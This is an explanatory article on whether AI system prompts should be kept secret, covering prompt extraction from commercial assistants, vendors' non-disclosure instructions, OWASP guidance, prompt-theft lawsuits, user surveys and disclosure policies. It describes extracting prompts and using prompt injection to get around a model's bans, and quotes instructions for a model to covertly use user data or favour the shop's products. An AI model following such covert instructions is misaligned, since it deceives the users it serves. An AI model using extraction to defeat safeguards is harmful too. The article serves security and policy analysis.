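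xAI opened the code of its own coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, after users discovered that it could upload whole folders of their files to the company. Willison found the system prompts in the code. The prompt for subagents, the helper models to which the main one hands work, still includes a non-disclosure instruction, although anyone can now read that prompt on GitHub.

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts, but it hasn't always tried hard to hide them. When it launched a study mode in July 2025, it said openly that the feature ran on custom system instructions written with teachers. Willison asked ChatGPT for those instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. Two weeks later, he described a hidden prompt in GPT-5 that applied even when outside developers supplied their own, and GPT-5 strongly resisted revealing it. The version another user extracted was mundane,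 with the date and a wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. Willison still wanted official documentation, because developers building on the model need to know everything that goes into it.

| Company | Chat products | Coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for Claude's website and phone apps, in an archive going back to July 2024, without the tool definitions | Claude Code's prompt not published |
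| xAI | Prompts for Grok and its bot on X, last updated in November 2025 | Grok Build's prompts, in its public code |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's prompts not published | Codex's instructions, in its public code |

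## Should system prompts be kept secret?

A company should publish the parts of a system prompt that affect how its product treats people, and should keep passwords out of the prompt. It has a better reason to keep tool definitions private, but that reason is mainly commercial.

The debate tends to conflate whether a company *can* keep a prompt secret, whether its security should depend on doing so, and whether users have a claim to see the text. These are separate questions, since a company might be able to hide a prompt that it ought to publish, or might have a good reason to hide one but no reliable way to do it.

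Suppose the garden shop with the chatbot called Fern adds three lines to its prompt:

> The password for the order database is trowel-88.
>
> Never advise a customer to mix weedkiller with another chemical.
>
> When a customer asks which product is best, recommend a Hollis product, even if another would suit them better.

Publishing the password would be dangerous, but publishing the safety rule would do little harm, and publishing the sales instruction would mainly embarrass Hollis. A policy of hiding or publishing everything treats all three lines alike.

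### Can a company keep a prompt secret?

Most companies that try to keep their system prompts secret rely on telling the model not to disclose them. Patsakis and colleagues searched prompts from 62 vendors for five defensive techniques: telling the model not to disclose the prompt, ranking whose instructions take priority, marking outside text as data, telling the model to ignore instructions inside that text, and telling it to refuse jailbreaks. They found at least one technique at 35 vendors (56%). Of these, 20 used only a non-disclosure instruction, 13 combined two or more techniques, and two used a single technique other than non-disclosure.

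By these figures, the search detected the instruction for at most 33 of the 62 vendors (53%), which is barely consistent with the statement by Neumann and colleagues that most providers use it. The search may have missed some instances because it looked for set patterns of words in a sample of each vendor's prompts. Developers who include the instruction can be forceful about it. The full set of prompts has 76 emphatic lines about protecting the prompt, more than it has about harmful content.

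A collection of leaked prompts can't be used to work out how often non-disclosure instructions succeed, because it leaves out the prompts that stayed secret. If it holds 50 prompts with such an instruction, they could be from 50 products that all leaked, a failure rate of 100%, or from 1,000 products of which 50 leaked, a failure rate of 5%. To measure the rate, researchers would have to choose products without regard to whether they had leaked, attempt extraction on all of them, and compare the results with the real prompts, which usually only the developers have.

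For a famous product, though, the failure rate per attempt hardly matters, because thousands of people may try and only one has to succeed and post the text for everyone to have it. This apparently happened within hours of Fable 5.2's release. Fern will attract far fewer attempts, so its prompt might stay private for years, but Hollis couldn't know whether it had.

### Should security depend on secrecy?

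The security argument for secrecy assumes that reading a prompt helps attackers, that hiding it stops enough of them to matter, and that no better protection is available.

Reading a system prompt can help an attacker by showing which restrictions to target. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, gives an example in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. An attacker extracts a prompt that bans offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to get around the bans.

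The advantage is often small, however. OWASP also points out that attackers can work out many of a product's rules by using it and watching how it responds. Even if the prompt is hidden, anyone who asks Fern about mixing weedkillers will discover the safety rule when Fern declines to help.

Another of OWASP's examples is less convincing. In it, a bank chatbot's system prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and OWASP warns that knowing this lets attackers get past the limit. But knowing the limit doesn't help them if the bank's payment software rejects transfers that exceed it. It helps only if nothing but the model enforces the limit, which is a much more serious security flaw than the leaked prompt.

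OWASP's entry reaches a similar conclusion, saying that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. OWASP recommends storing passwords and permission structures in systems that the model can't access directly, and enforcing permissions in ordinary software that behaves predictably and can be audited. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, it recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task needs. These measures better protect the information that would do the most damage if leaked. Hollis, for example, can move its database password into the software that looks up orders, and Fern will work just as well.

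The argument for secrecy is stronger for rules about what a model may say. Ordinary software can reject a payment over $5,000, but it can't reliably recognise a paragraph of dangerous gardening advice. OWASP suggests using a separate system to inspect the model's output, but that system will make mistakes too. A company could reasonably argue that hiding the prompt adds another imperfect layer of protection. However, hiding the whole prompt also hides the sales instruction, and a company worried about one safety rule could withhold that rule and publish the rest.

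OWASP has since widened its warning in a new edition of its list, which it published on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The internet company Akamai notes that "System Prompt Leakage" is now part of a broader category, "Hidden Context Exposure". The training company SecureFlag says this category also covers tool definitions and documents that the software retrieves for the model, and advises developers to assume that people can discover all of this material. The change is sensible because tool text makes up most of the longest extracted prompts.

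Passwords may be rare in system prompts, at least in the public collections. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automated checker over all 407 files, and its rule for secrets flagged four. When they read those four, they found no passwords or keys, only instructions on how to handle them. This is reassuring about the products whose prompts people bother to extract, but a small shop's hastily built chatbot is more likely to have a password in its prompt and less likely to end up in CL4R1T4S.

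### The commercial case

A company may spend months testing a prompt that a competitor could copy in seconds. Prompt text does seem to move between companies. Patsakis and colleagues found that half the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt for another assistant, Cline. The sentence that introduces the assistant is identical apart from the name. The prompts for Perplexity's browser assistant and Anthropic's Chrome extension overlap by 40% by the same measure. These overlaps don't establish who copied whom, whether the prompts drew on a common source, whether leaks were responsible, or whether anyone lost money.

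The best-known legal test of the commercial argument began in February 2025. OpenEvidence (2025), whose AI product answers doctors' medical questions, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. The full product is free, but only for licensed medical professionals. According to the complaint, Mullie registered with the credentials of a medical professional in Florida and then repeatedly tried to get the model to reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels" and sued for theft of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of contract, among other things. It said that how much Pathway had obtained "remains unclear". Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

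OpenEvidence compared ordinary testing of a competitor's product to buying a bottle of soda and tasting it, and prompt extraction to sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe. The comparison fits the alleged use of somebody else's credentials, but it fits the prompt less well, because a recipe is most of what makes a soda, while a prompt is only a small part of what makes an AI product. In its complaint, OpenEvidence says its access to new medical research as it appears sets it apart, and mentions a partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, neither of which a competitor would gain by copying the prompt.

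A prompt may not legally count as secret if the product will recite it. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that under US law, a trade secret must have economic value because it is not generally known or "readily ascertainable", and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Another law firm, Troutman (2025), asks whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify.

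A non-disclosure instruction might count as one of those reasonable measures. If so, a company has a legal reason to include one even if it expects the instruction to fail, so the instruction's presence is weak evidence of how well the company thinks it works. Contracts may offer stronger protection. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that breach-of-contract claims survived a motion to dismiss in litigation of this kind, and recommends strong terms of service alongside technical controls.

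The Pathway case did not resolve the trade-secret question. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity instead. About a week later, OpenEvidence settled a similar suit against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity then settled as well (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 20 October 2026).

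Even if courts eventually decide that a prompt can be a trade secret, the argument for secrecy will not apply equally to every line. Careful instructions for searching medical literature are valuable because they took work to get right. Fern's sales instruction required no such effort, and keeping it secret is valuable only because customers would discount Fern's advice if they knew about it, which gives them no reason to protect that value.

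### Do users have a claim to see the prompt?

Users have the strongest claim to see instructions that put the company's interests ahead of theirs in a way the answers don't reveal. Most people expect a shop to promote its own stock, but a customer who asks Fern which compost is best and is told a Hollis compost can't tell whether the model judged it best or would have named it regardless. Lin and colleagues quote a worse example from a real prompt, which tells the model to work a user's information into its replies subtly and never to mention accessing it.

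The survey by Neumann and colleagues offers some evidence of what users want. They explained system prompts to 109 people, showed them real examples, and asked about transparency and control. Of these, 67.9% definitely wanted some form of transparency, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Those who said it depended often mentioned sensitive subjects, such as medical or legal advice, or wanting to know why the AI had refused a request.

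Most participants in Neumann and colleagues' study wanted transparency, even though many accepted objections to it. When asked which general objections were valid, 72.5% accepted that transparency carried security risks, and more than half accepted that people might misuse the prompts.

When asked what they would like to see, participants chose the complete prompt most often, but it received only 27.0%, against 22.8% for a summary. The combined 89% therefore does not show support for publishing every prompt in full. Similarly, 78.9% wanted some influence over the system prompt, but only 8.3% wanted to edit it without restriction. More people preferred to set preferences (20.2%) or choose from ready-made options (14.7%).

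The sample also limits what the survey can show. With 109 people, the 89% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the sample were random. The participants all spoke English, 44% used AI at least daily, and only 11.9% said they had been unaware that system prompts existed. They had also just rated the risks of system prompts, which may have made transparency seem more urgent. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold outside Western countries, and that they measured what people say they want rather than what they do. People who say they want access to a system prompt may never read it.

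Most users can benefit from a public prompt without reading it, because a journalist or a competitor can find the line about recommending Hollis products and tell everyone else. Publication also helps outsiders notice when a company changes its instructions without announcing it, as people did with Grok's prompts in July 2025. But a suspicious line is only a reason to test the product, because models don't always follow their prompts, especially in long conversations.

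Neumann and colleagues mention government mandates that require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) is less strict. Under the order, developers of language models that federal agencies buy should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency part of this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, but they can also use specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order itself therefore doesn't force any company to disclose its prompt, and it gives the public no right to read one.

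### Options between secrecy and full publication

A company could compromise by publishing the behavioural rules and withholding the tool definitions, much as Anthropic does for its Claude apps. This fits what participants in the survey wanted. When they could pick particular topics, 20.5% of choices went to compliance and safety and 20.2% to the quality of responses, but only 7.6% to how the system operates, which includes its tools. But the company decides what counts as a behavioural rule. Hollis could move its sales instruction into the definition of Fern's product-search tool, as an instruction to list Hollis products first, and then truthfully say that it had published all of Fern's behavioural rules.

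A public change log would make it harder to add a new instruction unnoticed. Neumann and colleagues propose recording what changed, when, why and who approved it, along with the expected effects and a plan for reversing the change. Hollis would then have to give a reason for the sales instruction, which might stop somebody from adding it. But a log helps only if it is complete and current. xAI's public repository lacked a line that the company later blamed for Grok's behaviour, and has since fallen months behind. A log that the company's software updates whenever the prompt changes would be more trustworthy than one that an employee has to remember to update.

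Lin and colleagues accept that developers' reasons for secrecy are partly legitimate, and propose a confidential audit instead. Developers would submit their prompts before release to independent auditors, who would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness, and could certify those that passed. Developers whose prompts failed would get a report on what to fix. The public would see whether a product had a certificate, but not the prompt.

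This is the only one of these compromises that covers tool definitions as well as behavioural rules, so Hollis couldn't escape it by moving the sales instruction. It has two serious problems. First, a review before release doesn't cover later edits, and companies sometimes rewrite prompts overnight, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became too flattering. Auditors would also need to review changes and confirm that the running product uses the text they approved. Second, the public would have to trust the auditors' judgement on debatable cases. An auditor might approve an instruction as normal salesmanship when a customer would object to it, and the customer would never find out it was there.

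| Option | Database password | Weedkiller rule | Instruction to favour Hollis products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything secret | At risk if anyone extracts the prompt | Users discover it when Fern refuses | Customers don't know |
| Publish everything | Exposed at once, unless Hollis removes it first | Anyone can read and criticise it | Anyone can read it |
| Publish behavioural rules only | Not published, but still at risk from extraction | Anyone can read and criticise it | Public, unless Hollis puts it in a tool definition |
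| Add a public change log of those rules | Not published, but still at risk from extraction | Public, with a date and a reason | Public, with a date and a reason, unless it is in a tool definition |
| Confidential audit | Auditor can tell Hollis to remove it | Auditor can check that it is adequate | Auditor can refuse a certificate, but customers don't see why |

The password is unsafe in the prompt under any of the disclosure policies, so Hollis should move it elsewhere. It could then publish the rest of the prompt with almost no downside, except that it would have to defend or drop the sales instruction. A company with hundreds of pages of tool definitions has more to lose from full publication. It could publish its behavioural rules with a change log and submit the rest to an auditor, who could also check that the unpublished part contained no behavioural rules.
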